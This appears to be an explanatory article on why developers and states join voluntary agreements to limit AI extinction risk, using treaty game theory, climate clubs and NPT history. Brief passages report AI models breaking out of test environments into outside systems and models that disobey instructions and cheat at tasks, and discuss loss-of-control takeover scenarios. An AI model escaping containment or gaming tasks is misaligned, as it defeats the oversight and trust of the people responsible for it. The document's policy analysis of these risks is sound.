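# Voluntary international agreements on AI extinction risk, and what makes developers and states join them

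## Why joining is the hard part of an agreement on extinction risk

A voluntary international agreement on AI extinction risk is a set of commitments meant to lower the chance that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) kills all humans. It binds only the companies and states that choose to join. Extinction could happen through loss of control, where AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop them, or through misuse, where someone uses AI to make, for example, a new pathogen. Since 2023, companies have signed several modest voluntary agreements that touch on these dangers, and researchers have drafted much stricter voluntary agreements for governments.

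### The concern and its doubters

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Those companies are frontier developers, meaning that they train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Leaders from Meta, another large developer, had not signed, even though the statement required nothing of its signatories.

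The demand had become stricter by 2025. On 22 October, a group of scientists and public figures called for a ban on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build such systems safely and keep them under control, and until the public strongly supported building them. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the statement, Hardin names human extinction among the dangers in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026). The word "superintelligence" has since become ambiguous. President Trump has asked for American official documents to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Key4biz's *Più governance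 pubblica contro i rischi dell'AI, la ricerca*, so a White House text with "super intelligence" in its title may concern AI of any strength.

The warnings start from the fact that developers train AI systems on data instead of writing out their rules, so an engineer cannot read a system's aims off its code. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that the goals a developer specifies in training will stop mattering once a system can rewrite itself. Hinton talks more about how AI could kill people, including through engineered viruses and devastating cyberattacks. Both positions appear in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

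A newer part of the argument concerns the speed of AI progress. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper with 22 authors, notes that only thousands of people now do frontier AI research. Developers can run many copies of an AI system at once, so automating the research could add the equivalent of millions more researchers, who would then help build better systems. The paper estimates that, if nothing got in the way, progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half. People would then have less time and less knowledge to notice and correct faults. At the extreme, the paper says, a loss of control could end in the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026), which reports these figures, also lists the obstacles the paper identifies: models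 still disobey instructions and cheat at tasks, data and computing power are scarce, and a large model takes three months or more to train.

Nobody has a good way to put a number on this risk. Hinton has called a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but also said that nobody knows how to estimate it. In September 2026, Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 15% over three years. By November he was describing the chance of an AI takeover as something like a coin flip. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026), which reports both of Christiano's figures, calls the projection subjective. The two figures also measure different things. The coin flip assumes that the laboratories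 build as fast as they can and nobody intervenes. Neither figure is strictly a probability of extinction, since people might survive in a world that AI systems run.

Other experts think this whole line of thought is mistaken. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio, but unlike them he did not sign an October 2026 letter from scientists calling for independent supervision of the most advanced models. The letter followed a run of incidents in which AI models broke out of test environments and got into outside systems. LeCun attributes these mainly to engineering errors, according to TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu*. The technology news site The Decoder reports that some in the field regard extinction warnings as exaggerated or even strategic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, offers some grounds for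 that suspicion. He agrees that a commercial race makes harm more likely, but points out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress while his own company was beating OpenAI and preparing to sell shares to the public.

A warning about extinction risk can be self-serving and still be true. But a developer that thinks the danger is imaginary, or that the leading company is using the warning to keep its lead, will see only the disadvantages of signing. To bring such a developer in, an agreement has to offer a participation incentive, meaning anything that makes joining more attractive than staying out, such as access to a market, technology, money, insurance or legal certainty.

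### Why the concern leads to talk of agreements

A developer with no doubts about the danger could slow down on its own, but it would lose revenue, and probably some of its best researchers, to faster rivals. In return, it would get a small reduction in a risk that everyone faces, and its rivals would benefit just as much without slowing down. An outsider that benefits from others' restraint in this way is called a free rider.

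A company can sincerely believe in the risk and still be in this position. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and resigned in September 2026, wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes well "but they are locked in a race to get there first" (quoted in International Business Times). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes two problems that often occur together. The first is a race, in which competitive pressure directly reduces safety. The second can arise even when everyone accepts that a safety measure would benefit them all, because each may leave the spending to others or have no credible way to promise to do its share. The result is less safety than they would choose if they could decide jointly, which an agreement lets them do.

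Air gets cleaner when nine factories out of ten halve their smoke, but if nine developers out of ten hold back and the tenth builds a system that nobody can control, the nine may only have delayed the disaster. A delay is still useful if safety researchers use it well. This is the case for pacing, the deliberate slowing of capabilities without a halt in development, which Amodei (2026) urged on the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He rejects a full stop, and one of the reasons he gives in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. An outsider may therefore cause the disaster itself, and in the meantime it gives every other candidate a reason not to sign.

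### What "voluntary" can mean

People use the word "voluntary" for arrangements that differ a great deal in what happens after the signature.

Sometimes a voluntary agreement is a pledge that nobody can enforce. If a company pledges to test its models in a certain way before release and later stops, newspapers may complain, but the other signatories have no claim against it. In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with the White House that, according to TVN24, contains no enforcement mechanism. Pledges do have the advantage of speed. Amodei, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, argues that laws take time to pass while AI advances very quickly, so companies should set standards together in the meantime.

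"Voluntary" can also describe a contract, or an industry standard that a company adopts by contract. No company has to accept one, but a company that does gives someone else a right against it. If a developer promises an insurer that outside auditors may inspect its training runs and then locks them out, the insurer may be entitled to refuse a claim. A certification body can withdraw its certificate from a company that breaks the standard, and customers who require the certificate will go elsewhere.

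Treaties are also voluntary, in that no state has to enter one. A state usually signs a treaty first and ratifies it later. Ratifying means formally consenting to the treaty's obligations, often after a vote in the state's legislature. The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999, and the country has never ratified it. The treaty also has a minimum participation clause, a rule that an agreement takes effect only once a stated number or share of actors has joined. All 44 states named in the treaty must ratify it, and because several have not, it is still not in force thirty years later.

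A more solemn agreement does not necessarily have more force. A ratified treaty is law, but no world police force exists to enforce it against states, and a company may worry far more about a clause in an insurance policy. For the question of membership, it is useful to define a voluntary agreement broadly, as one that binds only those who choose to join, whether or not it is legally binding on them afterwards. The scientists' letter of October 2026, which called the industry's voluntary commitments insufficient, was criticizing pledges and not treaties, although treaties are just as optional to join.

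### Joining, complying and staying

A company or state that could join an agreement but has not is an outsider, and one that has joined is a member. Members must repeatedly decide whether to keep their promises and whether to stay. An agreement needs outsiders to join and members to comply and stay, and it can achieve some of these without the others.

In a hypothetical case, a pact requires the only five frontier AI developers to keep each newly trained model in isolation for ninety days of safety tests before using it to help build the next one. A large government customer announces that it will buy only from signatories, and all five join within a week. The pact doesn't provide for inspections, so when one developer hears in the second month that a rival has cut its tests to thirty days, it can't check the rumour. It also can't risk ignoring it, so it labels its next model an "update",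 which exempts the model from the ninety days. By summer all five are doing the same, but they remain members because they would lose the government's business if they left.

The developer with the rumour lacked verification, the means by which members check that others keep their commitments, such as inspections, audits and monitoring. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats verification as central to any confidence in compliance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, predicts that every party will want assurance that no other party is running a secret project.

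Even an honest member can leave an agreement openly. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examines arms-control and environmental treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement and finds none with criteria for ending the treaty as a whole. Most instead have a withdrawal clause, which sets out how a single member may leave and how much notice it must give. With AI, a sudden exit could be the most dangerous moment. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers two rival states or blocs that have agreed to restrain their race. If one breaks away, it improves its chance of winning, but both lose the reduction in risk that the agreement had brought. An agreement that relies on verification alone becomes unstable if either side believes the other might gamble on a quick and decisive advantage. Near-real-time checks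 would make that gamble harder, because the side that breaks away would have to gain its advantage within perhaps a matter of hours.

Joining the invented pact was easy because nobody was going to check compliance. If there were inspectors, each of the five developers would have to consider before signing that it would face a real ninety-day delay, and that a sixth company abroad might overtake it in that time. Some of the five would then stay out. Verification makes prospective members weigh the burden of complying when they decide whether to join, so the agreements most likely to reduce extinction risk also have the most trouble finding members. These agreements need expected membership, which means that joining remains legally optional but staying out has such serious disadvantages that nearly everyone joins.

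### Companies and states as members

It is not obvious who could join such an agreement. Company heads signed the one-sentence statement of 2023, and the September 2026 paper has 22 authors, including OpenAI's chief scientist, a cofounder of Anthropic and a vice-president of Meta. But RMF24's *Na taką samodzielność AI pozwolić nie możemy. Eksperci ostrzegają* points out that these authors signed for themselves and not for their employers, so their signatures do not commit any company to anything.

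A company that joins in its own right can bind itself and, through its contracts, put some pressure on suppliers and customers, but it has no power over foreign rivals. It may not even be free to make a deal with a domestic rival, because an agreement between companies to hold a product back tends to draw close scrutiny under competition law. Amodei concedes that some of the coordination he wants is legally challenging and will need government support.

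A state, unlike a company, can impose the same rule on every developer in its territory, including those that would never have volunteered, and to some degree on foreign developers that depend on its market or technology. To cover the rest it needs other states, which is why treaty proposals tend to begin with the two leading AI powers. The draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* relies on the United States and China to draw in nearly every other country with benefits, such as access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and with sanctions where those benefits fail.

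When a state joins an agreement on behalf of its companies, the government decides to join, but the companies have to comply. A government may be sincere in its promise and still not know what is happening inside its companies' laboratories. Governments and companies also want different things. An incentive strong enough to move a company, such as a large customer, may not sway a government that thinks mainly about its military position. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said that frontier AI development needed pacing. Key4biz reports that in the same month the US president told the United Nations General Assembly that he rejected what he called a globalist scheme to control AI.

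## When joining pays: a worked model

Economists who study environmental treaties have a simple way to work out how many countries will join an agreement when nobody can make them. Scott Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, reasoned that because no third party can enforce a treaty between states, a treaty can last only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, used a version in which each country's payoff rises by the same amount for each additional country that cooperates. That version needs only addition and subtraction, and much of its logic carries over from pollution to AI.

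### Ten actors and no penalty

This model uses invented numbers. It has ten equal actors, each of which can either hold back its most dangerous AI work or carry on. Each actor that holds back makes the world a little safer, which is worth 1 to every actor, including itself. It also loses revenue and influence worth 3.5.

An actor that holds back gives up 3.5 and gains 1, so it ends up 2.5 worse off than if it had carried on, however many others hold back. All ten therefore carry on, and each ends up with 0. If all ten held back, each would gain 10 and give up 3.5, ending up with 6.5. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because each actor does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

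Now suppose that some of the ten sign an agreement and decide together whether to hold back. Three signatories would each get 3 minus 3.5, a loss of 0.5, so they would not hold back. Four would each get 4 minus 3.5, a gain of 0.5. That small gain keeps the group together, because if one of the four left, the other three would stop holding back and the leaver would drop from 0.5 to 0. A fifth actor would get 4 by staying out and only 1.5 by joining, since the four will hold back either way. The group therefore stops at four. Each of the six outsiders gets eight times as much as each member, and all ten together get 26 of the 65 that full cooperation would bring.

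The ten could try to do better by all signing and threatening to stop holding back if anyone leaves. Standard results on repeated games suggest that this can work among patient actors who deal with each other for years. Barrett argues that the threat isn't credible in a large group. If one left, the other nine would get 5.5 each by continuing to hold back and 0 by carrying out the threat, so they would meet again and agree to continue. In the group of four, the threat is credible because the three who remain would prefer to stop holding back.

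Discouragingly, an agreement attracts the most members when it achieves the least, which Barrett proves for his model in general. If the cost of holding back rises from 3.5 to 9.5, an agreement is worthwhile only if all ten actors join. They all do, but each gains only 0.5. If the cost falls to 1.5, two actors are enough. Full cooperation would then be worth 8.5 to each actor, but the other eight stay out and get a benefit of 2 without holding back.

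The size of the group depends on the assumptions. FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture organization, has published a worked example of an earlier model by the same economist, in which each extra unit of restraint costs more than the one before and members do more as the group grows. With ten countries, the stable group has three members and achieves about 12% of the possible gain. Other cost and benefit curves give stable groups of anywhere from two to all ten countries, or no stable group. But when many countries are involved, nearly all of them sign only if cooperation would add very little. The example also doesn't explain how the group gets started when every country would prefer to be outside it.

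Barrett applies this theory only to states. Companies can sign a contract that courts can enforce if the law allows them to cooperate, and they can't negotiate openly if it doesn't. So it is safer to treat the ten actors as governments that answer for the developers on their territory.

### A penalty for staying out

Suppose that each member now does something to each outsider that costs the outsider 0.5, such as closing a market to it or refusing to sell it advanced AI chips. For the moment, assume that this costs the member nothing. An outsider facing four members gets 4 minus 2, which is 2. That is much less than before, but still more than the 1.5 it would get by joining. The comparison changes as more actors join:

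| Others already in | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out, no penalty | Payoff from staying out, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 6 | 3 |
| 7 | 4.5 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 5.5 | 8 | 4 |
| 9 | 6.5 | 9 | 4.5 |

When five others have joined, an outsider gets 2.5 whether it joins or stays out. Five is therefore the tipping point. With six or more members, every remaining outsider does better by joining, and the advantage grows with each further member. Once all ten are in, nobody leaves, because a leaver would face nine penalties and drop from 6.5 to 4.5.

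However, the group of four is also still stable. The same ten actors with the same penalty can end up with four members or ten, depending on what they expect each other to do. Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, describes this as a mixture of two games. Holding back is still a prisoner's dilemma, but joining becomes a coordination game, in which each party wants to join if enough others do.

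This helps to explain minimum participation clauses. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003) treat these clauses as a puzzle in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, asking why countries that know they will be tempted to free-ride would agree to bind themselves. In the example, an actor that joins early risks holding back at a loss while the others wait. A clause that keeps the treaty from taking effect until seven have signed removes this risk, because nobody has to hold back before then. Once six have signed, the next actor can get 3.5 by signing, or 0 if the treaty never takes effect, so it signs. The remaining three then join to escape the penalty.

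*The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements* (Barrett, 1997) found that a credible threat of trade sanctions may sustain full cooperation if the agreement also includes such a clause. Members then don't have to restrict any trade, because no outsiders are left. The 1987 treaty on the ozone layer, for example, bars members from trading ozone-destroying chemicals with outsiders.

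Setting the minimum at ten would not replace a penalty, even though each actor would know that the agreement fails unless it joins. If nine signed and one refused, the nine would do better to drop the minimum and go ahead for 5.5 each, and the tenth could count on that. If the nine did keep the minimum, a single actor could block the agreement for good, much as a few states have kept the nuclear test-ban treaty from taking effect.

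Penalties are also weak at the start, when there are few members to impose them. In the simulations in *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas*, the best policy was to use rewards alone while cooperation was low and switch to penalties once it passed a set level. In the ten-actor example with four members, a reward of a little more than 0.5 would make joining worthwhile for the fifth. Its restraint would be worth 4 to the existing members together, so they could provide that reward and keep most of the benefit.

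### Nordhaus's climate club

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), William Nordhaus used data on trade, output and emissions to estimate how large a penalty a real climate treaty would need. His model divides the world into 15 regions, including the United States, China and the European Union, and each decides whether to join a single treaty. Members must price their carbon dioxide emissions at or above an agreed target, while each outsider keeps the much lower price that best serves its own interests. Members charge the same tariff rate on all imports from outsiders, regardless of how much pollution their production caused.

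Nordhaus tested 44 versions of the club, combining four target prices, from $12.50 to $100 a ton, with eleven tariff rates, from 0% to 10% in one-point steps. For each version, a computer started with some set of members and repeatedly let randomly chosen groups of regions join or leave if that made them better off, until no group could gain by switching.

With no tariff, no region joined at any target price. At a target price of $12.50 or $25, every region joined if the tariff was 2% or more. At $50, a 5% tariff achieved over 90% of the possible gain from cooperation. At $100, some regions stayed out even with a 10% tariff. Across the 40 versions with a tariff, regions joined in 68% of cases on average, ranging from 45% for South Africa, whose economy depends heavily on carbon, to 88% for Canada. Six of the 44 versions never reached a stable membership. Nordhaus also started the model with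 the members that had binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty with no penalty for outsiders. Every run from that starting point ended with no cooperation.

In his example, all other high-income countries are members and the target price is $25. Compared with staying out, joining would cost the United States $8.2 billion a year if there were no tariff, but would leave it $44.1 billion a year better off with a 4% tariff.

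Much of that advantage comes from the tariffs the United States would charge the remaining outsiders. In the ten-actor example, pressure to join grows with each new member, but in Nordhaus's model a large importer can gain by joining first. At a 2% tariff, the United States would gain $23 billion a year as the club's only member, while staying out when everyone else was in would cost it $10 billion. This kind of club is therefore easier to start, provided that its tariffs are profitable for the members that charge them.

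The failure at $100 matters more for AI. A higher carbon price is much more expensive for members, but the tariff costs an outsider the same whatever the target. At medium tariff rates, a target of $100 produced a lower average carbon price worldwide than a target of $50, because most regions preferred to pay the tariff. An agreement to halt frontier training would likewise burden developers far more than a ninety-day test, and a penalty strong enough to bring full membership in the milder agreement might leave the stricter one with almost no members. The opposite mistake is to require so little that everybody signs. Barrett notes that free riding can survive in a treaty with full membership, since every member may be doing too little.

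### Would members carry out the penalty?

Nordhaus makes the optimistic assumption that outsiders do not retaliate, and proposes changing trade law to forbid retaliation. If each outsider in the ten-actor example retaliated with a penalty of 0.5 on each member, the tipping point would rise from five members to seven. Full membership would still be stable, but harder to reach. In a modelling study that Altiorem summarises, large climate coalitions cut emissions significantly, but retaliatory tariffs could do enough economic damage to cancel the benefit. Nordhaus also warns that linking a climate treaty to trade could endanger the open trading system, and he presents his results as an extended example, not a treaty proposal.

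Even without retaliation, a penalty usually hurts the members who impose it. If only one outsider is left and punishing it costs each of the nine members 0.2, each member would save 0.2 by ending the punishment. An outsider that expects them to do so will stay out, because it gets 9 unpunished and only 6.5 as a member. Nordhaus replies that small tariffs are an exception, since they improve the terms on which the importing country trades. Barrett argues that the ozone treaty's threat to restrict trade was credible because members feared that production would otherwise move to outsiders, so carrying out the threat was in their own interest. He did not expect this to hold everywhere, and in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) he warns that strong trade restrictions may lack both credibility and legitimacy.

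A member that stops selling an important good to an outsider loses the sale, so the case for such a restriction in an AI agreement depends on what else the member gains. A member that believes the outsider might use the good to build something dangerous has a reason to refuse even when nobody is monitoring its sales, while one that doubts the danger will look for exceptions.

Real actors also differ from one another, unlike the ten in the model. In *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, Eichner and Pethig (2015) modelled two groups of countries that differed in their demand for fuel and the damage they suffered from pollution. They found that threatening free riders with an embargo could be unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive, depending partly on how unequal the groups were.

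For AI, the most important difference among the actors is probably how much they believe in the risk. Suppose one of the ten thinks the danger is imaginary, so the others' restraint is worth nothing to it. It loses 3.5 by joining and 0.5 per member by staying out, so it will join only once eight others have. It then loses 3.5 instead of 4 and has good reason to resent the agreement. Barrett considers sanctions acceptable only against free riders, not against countries with no interest in what the treaty protects. Such countries also need compensation, which the ozone treaty gave to poorer members.

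### When one careless developer can harm everyone

In the ten-actor example, an outsider only fails to contribute its share of safety and cannot cause the disaster itself. Nordhaus's climate model leaves out a similar possibility. He writes that if damage became unlimited beyond some level of emissions, a treaty might survive the departure of one country but not of several, and designing it would raise different questions.

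Suppose, for illustration, that each of five developers has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance that all five avoid it is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59%, so the total risk is about 41%. If four of them join an agreement to stop, the risk falls to the fifth developer's 10%, so an agreement can remove about three-quarters of the risk even if one developer stays out.

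The agreement cuts total risk from 41% to 10% only if the fifth developer carries on as before. With its rivals no longer competing, it may build faster. If this doubles its own risk to 20%, total risk falls only to 20%. If its risk rises to 30%, the agreement reduces total risk by 11 percentage points, and at 41% there is no reduction. The fifth developer might also become more careful. If it was cutting corners only because four rivals were close behind, it could now slow down, and its risk might fall from 10% to 5%. Which of these happens depends a good deal on why it stayed out.

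The calculation also assumes that the five risks are independent, which may well be wrong. If all five developers train their systems in much the same way, the systems may share a hidden fault. In the extreme case, either all of them would fail or all would be safe. The total risk would then be 10% whether five developers continued or only one did, and the other four would have gained nothing by stopping, except perhaps some extra time. The reduction in risk from four developers stopping is therefore probably between zero and 31 percentage points, before accounting for anyone speeding up.

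Who joins can matter more than how many join. Suppose that four careful developers each pose a 2% risk and one careless developer poses a 30% risk. The total risk is about 35%. If the four careful developers sign and stop, it falls only to 30%, but if the careless one alone stops, it falls to about 8%. Careful developers are the most likely to volunteer, so a minimum participation clause that only counts members could take effect without the developers that pose the most risk. A clause that names the developers or states that must join would work better, although any of them could then block the agreement.

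### Joining and complying

According to Barrett, a treaty that can deter states from staying out needs no extra punishment to deter cheating. The worst a cheating member can do is act like an outsider, so a punishment strong enough to stop members from leaving will also stop them from cheating. But members can punish only the cheating they notice, and secret cheating is much harder to spot than a state staying out.

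An amateur model posted on an online forum in 2026 treats joining and complying as separate conditions. Its author reports no formal training in computer science or game theory, used AI to check the reasoning, and calls the values illustrative, but the arithmetic is easy to check. A developer can join and follow the rules, join and cheat in secret, or stay out for a payoff of 0. Joining adds 0.48 to the payoff, and following the rules subtracts 0.20. Cheating avoids that subtraction and adds a further 0.35, but hiding it subtracts 0.10. Inspectors catch and penalise a cheat half the time, and wrongly penalise an honest member 6% of the time. The penalty could be a fine or the loss of a licence or market access.

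An honest member gets 0.28 minus 6% of the fine, and a cheat gets 0.73 minus 50% of the fine. Honesty pays better than cheating if 44% of the fine is more than 0.45, so the fine has to exceed about 1.02. Honest membership pays better than staying out only if 6% of the fine is less than 0.28, so the fine also has to stay below about 4.67. Above that, a developer that intends to obey every rule will refuse to join because it might be punished by mistake.

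Another assumption is that membership becomes more valuable as coverage grows, where coverage is the share of frontier AI capacity that is inside the agreement and that members can credibly verify. The value of 0.48 corresponds to 60% coverage. A fine of 1.46 gives honesty the same advantage over cheating as over staying out. At that fine, coverage must exceed 36% before an honest developer wants to join. This threshold resembles a tipping point, and it depends on the fine. With a fine of 4, the threshold would be 55%.

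This model doesn't explicitly represent free riding, because an outsider gets 0 however many others join. The value of membership must therefore include only the benefits that members alone receive, such as contracts or technology, and not the safety that everyone enjoys. If those benefits did not grow with membership, having more members would not make joining more attractive to the next developer. The model also covers only one developer making one decision, so it can't show how one developer's choice changes another's.

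In this model, whether any fine can work depends on how accurate inspections are. If inspectors catch only a quarter of cheats, the fine must exceed about 2.37 to deter cheating, which is still below the maximum of 4.67 that honest developers will accept. If they catch fewer than about 16%, any fine large enough to deter cheating is more than honest developers will accept. Wrongful fines can have the same effect. If inspectors catch half of all cheats but also punish one honest member in five, the fine has to be above 1.5 to deter cheating and below 1.4 to keep honest members in.

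## The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: how nearly every state came to join

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) had 191 member states in May 2026 (Việt Nam News, *11th NPT Review Conference under Việt Nam’s presidency concludes*, 2026). All but five joined as states without nuclear weapons, promising never to acquire any and to let inspectors check. By Barrett's reasoning, a treaty attracts this many members only if it requires little of them or states lose a lot by staying out. Scholars still disagree about how well each explanation fits the NPT.

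### What the members promise

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China had done so. India first exploded a device in 1974, so it could join only by giving up its weapons.

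Article I forbids the five nuclear-weapon states to give nuclear weapons to anyone or to help other states make them. Article II forbids all other members to make or acquire nuclear weapons, or to seek help in making them. Article III requires only these other members to accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A state declares all its nuclear material, and inspectors compare its records with what they measure on site. They use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. The checks are meant to detect whether a state diverts uranium or plutonium from power stations and laboratories to weapons.

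For two decades inspectors mostly looked at what states had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War they discovered that Iraq, a treaty member, had run a large secret weapons programme, partly next to buildings they had been inspecting. The IAEA then drew up the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places and more information. Even treaty members can choose whether to accept these stricter checks.

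In return, Article IV recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and obliges members to share equipment, materials and knowledge for it as fully as possible. Article VI obliges all members to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and disarmament, but it sets no deadline and provides for no inspectors. The world's nine nuclear-armed states still had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

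A state can leave the treaty under Article X if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. It must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and describe the events, but nobody else has to accept its explanation.

### How membership grew

The treaty took effect in March 1970, once the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and forty other states had ratified it. This condition, a minimum participation clause, was fairly easy to meet. It named only three states, all of which already wanted the treaty, so France, China and India could not delay it by refusing to join.

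Membership grew from about 90 states in 1975 to about 140 in 1990, 178 when members met in May 1995, and 187 in 2000. South Africa joined in 1991, and France and China in 1992, more than twenty years after the treaty took effect. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which had Soviet nuclear weapons on their soil when they became independent, agreed to give them up and joined by the end of 1994. Argentina joined in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, after both had for years kept open the option of building nuclear weapons. The current count of 191 usually includes North Korea, because the other members have never formally settled whether its withdrawal in 2003 was valid. Israel, India and Pakistan, which all have nuclear weapons, never joined.

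The treaty had an initial term of 25 years, so in 1995 members had to decide whether it would continue. After an intense lobbying campaign by US diplomats, which reached governments as far away as the small Pacific islands, they extended it indefinitely. Members would not have to vote on renewal again, but the non-nuclear states could no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse, which was probably their best means of pressing the five nuclear-weapon states to disarm.

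### Why states joined

Many members gave up little by joining. A small country with no nuclear industry and no nuclear-armed enemy would not have built a bomb anyway, and membership gave it a claim to civilian nuclear technology and good standing with powerful states. It is harder to explain why states that could have built a bomb joined.

Several of these were American allies. The United States promised to defend West Germany, Japan and South Korea, which reduced their need for nuclear weapons of their own and let Washington put pressure on them by threatening to withdraw its protection. When the United States pulled about 20,000 troops out of South Korea in the early 1970s, President Park Chung-hee responded by starting a secret nuclear weapons programme. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 but kept trying to buy a French plant for separating plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. It cancelled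 the purchase in 1976 because American officials warned that going ahead would endanger both the alliance and American help with civilian reactors.

The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the treaty together, though they agreed on little else at the time. Both wanted to keep the number of nuclear states small, and Moscow particularly wanted to keep West Germany from becoming one. Each then pressed its own allies and customers to join. North Korea, for example, joined in 1985 because Moscow made membership a condition of a reactor deal.

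Washington also threatened sanctions. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) argues that this threat has deterred states from starting weapons programmes, though it finds that since the late 1970s sanctions have failed to stop programmes already under way. The record of sanctions looks poor because they fall mostly on governments that had already decided to accept them, while governments deterred by the threat never start a programme and so don't appear among the cases.

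Trade rules took a long time to resemble the penalty on outsiders in the ten-actor model. Article III lets a member sell nuclear material and specialised equipment to an outsider as long as the nuclear material involved is under safeguards. This originally gave outsiders an advantage over members without nuclear weapons, which had to open all their peaceful nuclear activities to inspection. An outsider could buy a reactor and accept inspectors only at that site.

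India's 1974 test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied in exchange for little more than a promise of peaceful use. In 1975 seven supplier states formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and two years later they agreed on a common list of export controls. Canada and the United States also began to require safeguards on all of a customer's nuclear activities, even if the customer had not joined the treaty. The whole group adopted that rule in 1992. From then on, a state outside the treaty could buy from the main suppliers only by accepting much the same inspections as a treaty member, so it gained little by staying out unless it wanted weapons. The group's rule came too late to explain why the first 140 or so members joined, though it may have influenced Argentina and Brazil.

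Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that people overstate how much the spread of reactors brings countries closer to a bomb. A country with a nuclear energy programme has more technical ability, but other governments are more likely to detect a weapons programme alongside it, and sanctions would do the country more harm. If Miller is right, the technology that attracts a state to the treaty also makes it riskier for that state to break the rules later.

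### South Africa gives up its bombs, and India keeps them

South Africa completed six nuclear weapons in secret, and is the only country to have given up nuclear weapons it built itself. In the 1970s the United States stopped supplying fuel for its research reactor, and later refused to fuel its first nuclear power station unless South Africa joined the NPT and accepted full safeguards. The government continued anyway and enriched its own uranium.

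By the end of the 1980s, South Africa had less reason to want nuclear weapons. Cuban troops had agreed to leave nearby Angola, the Cold War was ending, and F. W. de Klerk, who became president in 1989, wanted to end the country's isolation. He ordered engineers to dismantle the bombs, and South Africa joined the treaty in July 1991. He did not tell the public about the bombs until 1993. IAEA inspectors then went through years of production records to check that no material was missing.

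De Klerk could have dismantled the weapons without joining the treaty, but few governments would have believed him. Joining gave South Africa a way to prove that it had changed, and so to return to normal trade. For more than a decade, while the government felt threatened, the prospect of normal trade had not been enough to persuade it to join.

India gained access to much of the nuclear trade without joining the treaty. In September 2008, at the United States' urging, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its 1992 rule. India agreed to separate its civilian nuclear sites from its military ones, put the civilian ones under safeguards and continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests. It kept its weapons, and inspectors still could not enter the reactors it classed as military.

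Defenders of the exemption argued that India was never going to disarm, so the choice was between more inspections and fewer. Critics replied that India had waited until the penalty was lifted, and that members had given up nuclear weapons in exchange for trade that India could now have while keeping its own. Both points seem right. In the ten-actor model, an exemption like this makes staying out more attractive to any actor that expects to get one. No member left the treaty in protest, perhaps because few other countries could hope for the same treatment. India had a huge market, and Washington wanted it as a partner against China.

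### Did the treaty change anyone's behaviour?

If 80 out of 100 states have no interest in nuclear weapons and join a treaty, while the 20 that want them stay out, no member will build a bomb and many outsiders will, even though the treaty changed no state's decision. Statisticians call this a selection problem, and it affects every comparison between NPT members and outsiders.

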